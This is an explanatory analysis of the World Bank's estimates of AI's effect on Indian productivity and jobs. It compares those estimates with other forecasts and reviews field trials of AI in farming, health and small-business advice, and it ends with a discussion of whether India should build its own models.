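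Estimates of productivity gains have to weight tasks by their value. Farming employs more than 40% of Indian workers but produces less than a fifth of the country's output, so saving time on office work usually adds more to GDP than saving the same amount of time on farm work.

With invented inputs, the formula gives results close to both ends of the Bank's range:

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
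| Tasks affected | 20% | 20% |
| Adopted | 20% | 80% |
| Saving per task | 25% | 50% |
| Total gain over ten years | 1% | 8% |

The share of tasks is the same in both cases. Adoption accounts for a factor of four and the saving per task for a factor of two.

The Bank's low estimate of extra annual growth, compounded over ten years, would make output per worker 1% higher than it would have been without AI (1.001¹⁰ = 1.010). The high estimate would make it 8.3% higher (1.008¹⁰ = 1.083). A worker who would have produced ₹300,000 a year would produce about ₹303,000 under the low estimate or ₹325,000 under the high one.

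Gains of 0.1 or 0.8 percentage points a year are both small compared with India's ordinary growth. If output per worker grew by 5% a year without AI, it would rise by 63% in a decade. The smaller gain would increase that to 64%, and the larger to 76%.

The high case above looks optimistic for India. It implies that AI will make 16% of tasks more productive after allowing for adoption (20% × 80%). American studies estimate 5% to 15%, and the World Bank expects a lower share in developing economies. Savings of 50% are also at the optimistic end. Some studies of individual tasks have found gains that large, but customer-support agents in the Philippines became only 15% more productive with AI assistance, and some expert users gained nothing or became slower.

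Investment could supply part of the gain in output per worker. Many economists estimate total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a given amount of labour and capital together. To convert between TFP and output per worker, the Bank's economists assume that capital receives a third of income, so a 1% rise in TFP corresponds to a 1.5% rise in output per worker once firms have bought equipment to match. On that assumption, AI would need to raise TFP by only about 5.5% for output per worker to rise by 8.3%. Savings of 50% on 11% of tasks would be enough, and that share of tasks is within the American range but still high for India.

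The same conversion helps to explain the low end of the Bank's range for India. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would add about 0.07 points a year to American TFP, or 0.1 points to labour productivity. Optimists expect about 1 point a year for TFP, or 1.5 for labour productivity. The low end of the Bank's range is therefore the same as Acemoglu's estimate, and the high end is about half the optimistic one.

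Firms' own expectations fit the high end of the estimates better than they seem to. Nearly three quarters of Indian firms expect little or no gain from AI over three years, but the average expected gain can still be substantial if some of the others expect large gains. For example, if 74% expect nothing, 18% expect 5% and the remaining 8% expect 20%, the average is 2.5% over three years, or about 0.8% a year. This is weak support for the high estimates, because the 5% is a guess and the survey leaves out farms and tiny businesses.

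### How the Bank's range compares with others

Tom Orlik, chief economist at Bloomberg Economics, told Business Standard that AI could add as much as 0.9 percentage points to India's annual GDP growth if it mainly makes workers more productive rather than replacing them (*AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India*, 2026).

GDP growth is roughly the sum of growth in employment and growth in output per worker. If AI has no effect on employment, Orlik's estimate of 0.9 points is comparable with the Bank's 0.8 and only slightly higher. If AI also replaces workers, the two estimates can differ widely. For example, if productivity grew 0.8 points faster and employment 0.5 points slower, GDP would grow only 0.3 points faster. Orlik said nobody yet knows which path will prevail, so 0.9 is an upper limit for the favourable case.

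Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 0.4 to 0.8 points a year to India's labour productivity growth over the next decade, according to *AI to Benefit 48% of India's Non-Agricultural Workforce* (2026). Finger and Suphaphiphat report IMF simulations in which total factor productivity in emerging Asia, including India, rises by 0.3 to 3 points over the whole decade, not each year.

| Estimate | As published | Output per worker after ten years |
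|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 0.1–0.8 points a year, labour productivity | 1.0% to 8.3% higher |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.4–0.8 points a year, labour productivity | 4.1% to 8.3% higher |
| IMF staff | 0.3–3 points over a decade, TFP | About 0.5% to 4.5% higher |
| Orlik | Up to 0.9 points a year, GDP | Up to 9.4% higher |

The IMF row uses the Bank's assumption about capital. The last row assumes that Orlik's gain lasts ten years and employment doesn't change. The Bank and Goldman agree on the high end, but Goldman's low end is four times the Bank's. IMF staff scaled their results by countries' preparedness for AI, and India's middling score on the IMF's index would limit its gain.

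These forecasters may well be sharing assumptions, so their agreement at the high end isn't strong evidence. Earlier technologies provide a separate comparison. According to figures that the World Bank cites, electrification may have added about 0.9 points a year to TFP growth in Europe once factories had adopted it, and information technology later added about 0.5 in the United States. On the same assumption about capital, those equal about 1.35 and 0.75 points of labour productivity growth. At the high end, AI would raise labour productivity growth in India about as much as information technology did in the United States, but only about 60% as much as electrification did in Europe. Electrification took decades because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

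A delay in productivity gains would lower the ten-year totals. Orlik expects the gains to take three to five years, since firms have to build AI into their processes and systems. If India gained nothing for four years and then 0.8 percentage points a year for six, output per worker would be 4.9% higher at the end of the decade, compared with 8.3% if the gains began immediately.

### Call centres, back offices and entry-level technology jobs

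The national shares are small, but the risk is concentrated in call-centre and office work. The World Development Report warns that countries dependent on business-process outsourcing, where companies pay outside firms to do this work, will come under pressure as AI automates it, IANS reported. India is one of the largest suppliers of these services. Business Today concluded from the report that disruption in India may begin among white-collar and entry-level workers. Goldman Sachs also rated clerical support jobs as having the highest risk of substitution.

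Job listings in the South Asian occupations most exposed to AI fell by around 20% after the release of ChatGPT, according to World Bank findings from October 2025 (NDTV, 2025). Listings do not directly measure employment, and AI may not have caused all of the fall, because technology companies around the world were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, April 2026* (2026) again found job prospects worsening in activities exposed to AI.

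According to slides that the World Bank (2026) presented in Tokyo, rapid AI adoption in the outsourcing industry came with a surge in exports and with job losses for younger workers at upper-middle skill levels, while more experienced workers became more productive.

Exports can rise while recruitment falls. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents and hires 20 a year to replace those who leave. Its export work then grows by 10%, and AI makes each agent 15% more productive. It now needs only 96 agents (110 ÷ 1.15), so it hires 16. Recruitment has fallen by a fifth, although nobody has lost a job. Counts of dismissals don't include the graduates who would otherwise have been hired.

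The World Bank's October 2026 regional report found that business links between South Asian suppliers and American customers grew faster where both were in sectors more exposed to AI. This also weakens the fear that American companies will use AI to bring outsourced work home. The finding is evidence of demand for South Asian firms, but it reveals little about employment, because a link counts once whether the supplier puts ten people or 10,000 on the contract.

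Indian technology companies give a more hopeful account. *AI and Jobs: This Time Is No Different*, an industry survey by Mishra, Kedia and colleagues for ICRIER, found higher demand in occupations more exposed to AI. The study had a corporate sponsor, but its finding may still be right. An occupation such as software development includes both senior engineers and trainees, so total demand can rise while companies hire fewer trainees.

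New AI jobs are unlikely to absorb many of those trainees soon. Business Today reports that in the first half of 2025, the share of online job listings that mentioned AI skills was more than five times as high in rich countries as in middle-income ones. Foreign companies' capability centres are employing more people, which helps, but they also compete for the most skilled graduates.

### Whether better AI has overtaken the models

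All these estimates depend on a judgment about what AI could do at a particular date, and AI has improved quickly since then. In the *Economic Survey 2025-26*, India's finance ministry acknowledged considerable uncertainty about AI's capabilities and costs because the technology is still changing.

The exposure scores are the oldest part of these estimates. Felten, Raj and Seamans published theirs in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and the Bank cited them again in its October 2026 regional report. By late 2026, AI agents could write and test software with little supervision, and voice systems could handle whole telephone conversations. The scores are based on ten uses of AI that include neither of these abilities.

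Updating the scores might change the 14% less than expected, because the Bank compares each occupation with the median. If AI became twice as relevant to every job, the median would also double and no job would change category. Jobs change category only if the order of occupations changes. The method is therefore reasonably good at identifying which jobs AI affects most, and it had already placed call-centre work in the most vulnerable group. But it can't measure how much the danger to those jobs has grown.

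The 4.5% figure is more likely to be out of date, since it is an estimate of how many jobs AI can automate, and that number should rise as AI improves. Much of the increase would be in office work and programming. Farm and building work would change little, so the share of jobs AI can automate in India should stay well below the share in rich countries.

The evidence on savings per task is also becoming outdated. In the study of Philippine support agents, AI suggested replies, but a person still handled the customer. A 15% gain is a fair measure of that kind of help, but a system that handles the whole call could save most of the cost of the call. The agent would then also move from Orlik's favourable case to the one in which productivity rises and jobs disappear.

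But better AI doesn't raise national productivity much if few firms use it. Suppose progress raises the share of tasks affected in the low case above from 20% to 30% and the saving from 25% to 50%, while adoption stays at 20%. The gain over ten years rises from 1% to 3%, or about 0.3 points a year. If adoption also rises to 80%, the gain reaches 12%, or 1.1 points a year, which is above both the Bank's range and Orlik's limit.

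The 0.8 figure isn't a ceiling. The World Bank has a "transformative" scenario in which global productivity grows by 2.7% a year, 1.9 percentage points faster than its baseline, though it treats this as an illustrative upper bound that is especially optimistic for developing economies. Adoption also depends partly on capability. Indian firms took up chatbots quickly once these became good, cheap and easy to use, and agents that need less supervision could spread in the same way. They would spread more slowly among firms that still keep their stock and accounts on paper, because agents can't read those records.

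## Field trials and the World Bank's advice

The World Bank's growth estimates assume that many more Indian firms and workers will take up AI, and its advice is about how to achieve this. Vincent Belinga told the news agency ANI, in an interview that Webindia123 published, that the Bank's sequence for India is adoption, then adaptation, then frontier models only where the country has a comparative advantage. The advice depends on small AI working. Randomised trials partly support this for farming and health, but very few have tested AI in businesses like those in the Bank's survey.

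### The argument for adopting first

The Bank objects to frontier models mainly because of their cost. Five American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the full text of the Bank's 2026 World Development Report. That is nearly 700 times the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Belinga pointed out that India has competing development needs.

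Most users also don't need a frontier model. In 2022, a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT needed 540 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024, 3.8 billion were enough. At one byte per parameter, a model that size takes up 3.8 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop and some phones. The price of output at that level fell from about $20 to a few cents.

But imported tools often fail in new surroundings, so the Bank expects more from adapting them. Its example is a screening tool for diabetic eye disease that rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in the training images. Fixing such problems takes local data, some computing power and people who know the work.

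An organisation that adapts an open model can run it on its own machines or pay a company for each use. Running its own costs more at the start and less per use, so the choice depends on volume:

break-even number of uses = set-up cost ÷ (price per use of the bought service − cost per use of the own model)

Suppose a ministry spends ₹50 million setting up its own model, which then costs ₹0.10 per question, while a commercial service charges ₹0.50. The ministry would break even after 125 million questions. Kisan e-Mitra, the chatbot for the government's PM-KISAN income support for farmers, handled about 2.7 million questions in 186 days, or 5.3 million a year. At that rate, the ministry would need about 24 years to recover its money. Bhashini, the government's translation and speech platform, has run AI models more than four billion times, according to KPMG, so running its own model would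 pay off quickly at these prices.

### Skills, infrastructure, access and rules

In its October blog post, the World Bank recommended that governments support AI adoption by strengthening digital foundations, improving workforce skills, using more AI in public services, and setting rules that manage risks without blocking innovation. Firms' needs grow with each stage of adoption. A firm can start using a ready-made chatbot with a phone and an internet connection, but a company that builds a tool for Marathi-speaking shopkeepers also needs Marathi data, computing power and engineers.

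Small firms mainly need information and finance, and information is cheaper for a government to provide. The World Bank suggests opening government data to developers and giving them access to computing power. It also wants public buyers to favour tools that work offline and keep data in the country.

Clear rules matter because companies delay using AI when they don't know what the law permits. Privacy is already a practical issue. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports that KATHIR, a farming platform that Kerala's government is developing with the Bank's support, holds data on more than three million farmers. Officials use the platform to map crops, estimate yields and direct subsidies, so farmers have reason to care who else can see their records.

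Even with these measures, some uses of AI will not be worthwhile. The Bank notes that shops in poorer countries rarely install automated checkouts because cashiers cost less than the sensors and software.

### Monsoon forecasts

Farmers who depend on rain have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Seed sown after an early shower can die in a dry spell, but farmers who wait too long lose part of the season. Most public forecasts have covered only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) compared six AI weather models on the harder task of predicting when continuous rain would begin in each area. The results helped India's agriculture ministry choose two models, which it blended into forecasts for 38 million farmers in 2025.

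The project is a good example of adaptation because India needed its own data but didn't have to build a weather model from scratch. According to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026), the project used AI models that Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had made public. The India Meteorological Department supplied 125 years of rain-gauge records.

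Michael Kremer, the Bank's chief economist, said the system had predicted the unusual monsoon of 2025, according to IANS's *India’s progress in AI holds lessons for wider developing economies* (2026). One season is weak evidence for a forecast that gives probabilities. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of steady rain by 20 June, steady rain that starts on 25 June doesn't prove it wrong. Researchers have to check whether the rain came in time for about 70% of many such forecasts. Even an accurate forecast may not raise anyone's income.

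### The Telangana trial

The evidence that farmers benefit comes from Telangana. IANS reported that only some farmers there had net savings of up to $560, while others increased their spending by as much as a third after receiving a forecast.

The description matches a randomised trial by the economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues, who assigned 250 villages to three groups. One group received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival well in advance, another received insurance instead, and the control group received neither. Farmers who learned that the rains would be worse than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs.

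These opposite responses are good evidence that farmers used the information. They also explain the words "up to", because the $560 almost certainly applies only to farmers who got bad news. If those farmers were a third of the total and nobody else gained, the average gain across all farmers would be $187. "Net savings" in a household survey usually means savings minus debts, so the figure isn't a rise in farm profits.

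The trial's forecast came from a statistical method developed at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, not from the AI models that the ministry used in 2025. The World Bank calls the Telangana forecasts "AI-generated", which stretches the term. The trial shows that a good early forecast is valuable to farmers, whatever method produces it.

The case for the national programme therefore combines separate findings that farmers act on good forecasts, AI models can make them, and the ministry can send them out. Some of the benefit could be lost in practice. If half of the 38 million farmers read the message and a fifth of those changed their plans, the forecast would affect 3.8 million. If millions of farmers switched to the same crop, its price would fall, and a trial in 250 villages would probably not detect this.

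### Tuberculosis screening

AI screening for tuberculosis (TB) is easier to test because a laboratory can establish who has the disease. The software examines chest X-rays and flags people who should have a laboratory test. The measures of its accuracy are sensitivity, the share of people with TB it flags, and specificity, the share of people without TB it clears.

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB, using software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The software flags 90 of the people with TB, but also 2,970 of the 9,900 without it. Only about 3% of the 3,060 people flagged have the disease, and the clinic has to pay for laboratory tests for all of them.

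The Bank highlights Cough Against TB, an Indian phone app that analyses the sound of a person's cough, because it flagged nine in ten people who had the disease. This figure is the app's sensitivity, which is not enough on its own to judge a tool, because one that flagged everybody would find every case. The figure also comes from the website of Wadhwani AI, which built the app with India's TB programme.

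The evidence for X-ray software is stronger. The Indian government compared qXR, a program from Qure.ai, with radiologists' usual readings at clinics in Maharashtra. The software was more accurate and cost less. In Nigeria, researchers assessed adding AI-assisted portable X-ray machines to lung health camps, where health workers were already asking people about their symptoms. The AI screening found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly. So the software is good value where it replaces a radiologist's reading of an X-ray that a clinic would have taken anyway, but much less attractive where the health service also has to buy the X-ray machines.

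Neither assessment followed patients to see whether they recovered. Peter MacPherson and colleagues came closer with a trial in Malawi, which randomly assigned nearly 1,500 adults with a cough to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus a chest X-ray read by software. Patients in the X-ray group started TB treatment sooner than those in usual care. But the trial can't separate the benefit of the software from that of the X-ray, because no group had X-rays read by a radiologist.

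India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said at the Delhi launch of the World Development Report that TB detection had risen by 35% and that sugarcane yields in Baramati, Maharashtra, had risen by 40% with 30% less water and fertiliser, IANS reported. He didn't cite a study for either claim. Detection can rise simply because health workers screen more people, and yields also depend on the weather and on which farmers sign up.

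### Reach and results

Many figures for Indian AI services measure how widely people use them, or just how much data they hold. The table combines figures from the Bank and KPMG.

| Service | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Krushi Samruddhi, farm advice in Odisha | More than 7 million | Farmers served |
| Kisan e-Mitra, questions about PM-KISAN | About 2.7 million in 186 days | Questions handled |
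| MahaVISTAAR, farm advice in Maharashtra | More than 3 million | Downloads |
| KATHIR, farm advice and records in Kerala | More than 3 million | Farmers in its database |
| Bhashini, translation and speech | More than 4 billion | Runs of an AI model |

These numbers aren't comparable. A farmer can download MahaVISTAAR and never open it, and KATHIR's database can include farmers who have never heard of the platform. Answering one spoken question through Bhashini may take four model runs: one to recognise the speech, two to translate the question and the answer, and one to read the answer aloud. At that rate, four billion runs would be one billion questions.

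The Bank says Kisan e-Mitra handled nearly seven times as many questions as staff could have answered by hand. That is evidence of demand, since farmers presumably wouldn't keep using it if it were useless, but it is weaker evidence of benefit. To judge the benefit, the ministry would need to know how many callers had a missing payment and how many then received it.

Odisha's phone advisory service for farmers, formerly called Ama Krushi, has the best evidence. India has about one farm adviser for every 5,000 farmers, while national guidelines call for one for every 400 to 1,100, depending on the terrain. In a randomised evaluation among rice farmers, published in 2025, Shawn Cole and colleagues found that the service improved farming practices, increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost.

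The ratio is high mainly because phone delivery is cheap, costing as little as $0.15 per farmer a year, compared with $30 to $35 for advice in person. At $0.15, benefits of 9 to 15 times the cost come to between $1.35 and $2.25 a year, which is an excellent return on public money but won't change a farmer's income much.

The trial probably didn't test AI either. The Bank groups Ama Krushi with services that use phone calls and automated voice menus, and says AI features came later. The seven million farmers were not the trial's sample, so the trial doesn't show that all of them gained as much as the rice farmers did.

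Precision Development, the non-profit that developed the service, also published the evaluation. Cole and Kremer are two of its co-founders, and its staff helped prepare the monsoon forecasts for farmers. Random assignment guards against many kinds of bias, but a trial by outsiders would increase confidence in the results.

The Bank also lists DIKSHA, India's online platform for schools, as an example of personalised learning. Its review of AI tutoring covers six studies in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States, but none in India. On average, 30 sessions raised learning by 0.12 standard deviations, which the Bank equates to about half a year of school. In the Turkish trial, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost access to it than students who had never had one, but a version with safeguards largely avoided the problem. Because a tool's design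 matters so much and none of the studies took place in India, DIKSHA needs its own trial to measure its effect on Indian pupils.

### AI advice for small businesses

The most relevant trial for the firms in the Bank's survey took place in Kenya and lasted about five months. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of the 640 small-business owners in the trial an AI assistant on WhatsApp, which answered questions about topics such as stock, customers and marketing. They gave a control group a standard business guide.

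The assistant made no clear difference to sales and profits on average. Businesses that were already doing well improved their results by about 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while weaker businesses did about 8% to 10% worse. The World Bank reports that only the stronger businesses benefited, and that their owners were better at choosing and applying the advice. Its summary doesn't mention that the weaker businesses did worse, which matters for a policy of giving such tools to everyone.

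The result fits the Bank's survey, in which productive and innovative firms were the most likely to use AI. The firms that already use it may be those with the most to gain. If so, persuading the other three quarters of firms to try a chatbot could raise the adoption rate without raising productivity much. Managers still have to recognise which suggestions are worth following, so training should cover how to judge advice as well as how to ask for it.

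Kenya's result may not carry over exactly. The trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a better model might give weak businesses fewer harmful suggestions. Many of the businesses were smaller than those in the Bank's survey, so in that respect the trial is a better guide to the tiny Indian businesses the survey left out.

The farming and health trials are little help in judging whether a textile workshop should pay for AI. The government or a donor paid for those services, and each service helped with one narrow decision, such as when to sow or whom to test. A workshop owner has to find a use for AI, pay for it and change how the staff work. The trials do suggest that AI tools for small firms should also begin with one costly decision, such as how much stock to order, and should work on a phone the owner already has.

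The Bank is well placed to run a trial in India because it has contact details and past answers for the 1,355 firms in its follow-up survey. It could offer training and a free subscription to a random half of the firms that don't use AI, then call both groups a year later to compare their sales and costs.

### Whether India should build its own models

India's government largely agrees with the Bank about frontier models. In *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the latest Economic Survey, the finance ministry observed that training the most advanced models takes so much capital, computing, data and energy that it favours a small set of firms. The ministry concluded that India's advantage lies in applying AI to real economic problems rather than copying frontier-scale development.

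Yet the government also pays for Indian models. One of the IndiaAI Mission's seven pillars supports indigenous foundation models, general models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The mission has supplied chips to a domestic developer to train a local-language model, and the Bank cites this as a useful form of public support. The Bank and the government therefore disagree more about how many models India should train, and how large they should be, than about whether it should train any.

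Dependence on foreign suppliers is a good reason for India to train some models of its own. A foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw a service, and its government can restrict exports. Small AI doesn't always avoid this dependence, because the Bank's definition includes phone services that rely on a large model in a distant data centre. Two of the Bank's five main examples work that way. A farmer who uses such a service on a basic phone would still lose it if the supplier cut it off.

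Open models offer better protection, because a company can't take back a model that Indian developers have already downloaded. But the Bank reports that the share of notable new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. If companies stopped releasing them, the models Indian developers already have would slowly become outdated.

Building a frontier model wouldn't make India independent either, since India would still need foreign chips. The Bank prefers combining open models with computing centres that several countries share. That seems enough for most businesses, which can switch to another supplier. It is less reassuring for defence, tax records or other services that the state can't do without for even a few weeks.

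AI models' weak coverage of Indian languages is a better reason to adapt existing models than to spend on frontier ones. A few languages dominate the text used to train AI models, but Southeast Asia's SEA-LION models sometimes outperform the largest global models in the region's languages, at far lower cost. For India, collecting speech and text in more languages would probably help more people than training one very large model.

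The hardest objection for the Bank to answer is that India could lose expertise if it only adopts existing models. Engineers who adapt finished models don't learn everything involved in training one, and those who want to learn may move abroad. The Bank expects countries to gain experience by adapting models and move on to more advanced work later. It cites Malaysia, which assembled and manufactured chips for decades before a local company launched the country's first domestically designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025. A critic could use the same example to argue that India should start training models now, because AI changes too quickly to wait decades.

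Selective investment is a reasonable answer if it keeps a few Indian teams training models from scratch at a modest scale. In his interview with ANI, Belinga didn't name the areas where India has an advantage. Speech recognition for Indian languages is a strong candidate, because India has the speakers, the demand and a public platform that already handles large volumes. The government could test each new model against the best open model adapted with the same data, and stop funding any that don't do better.
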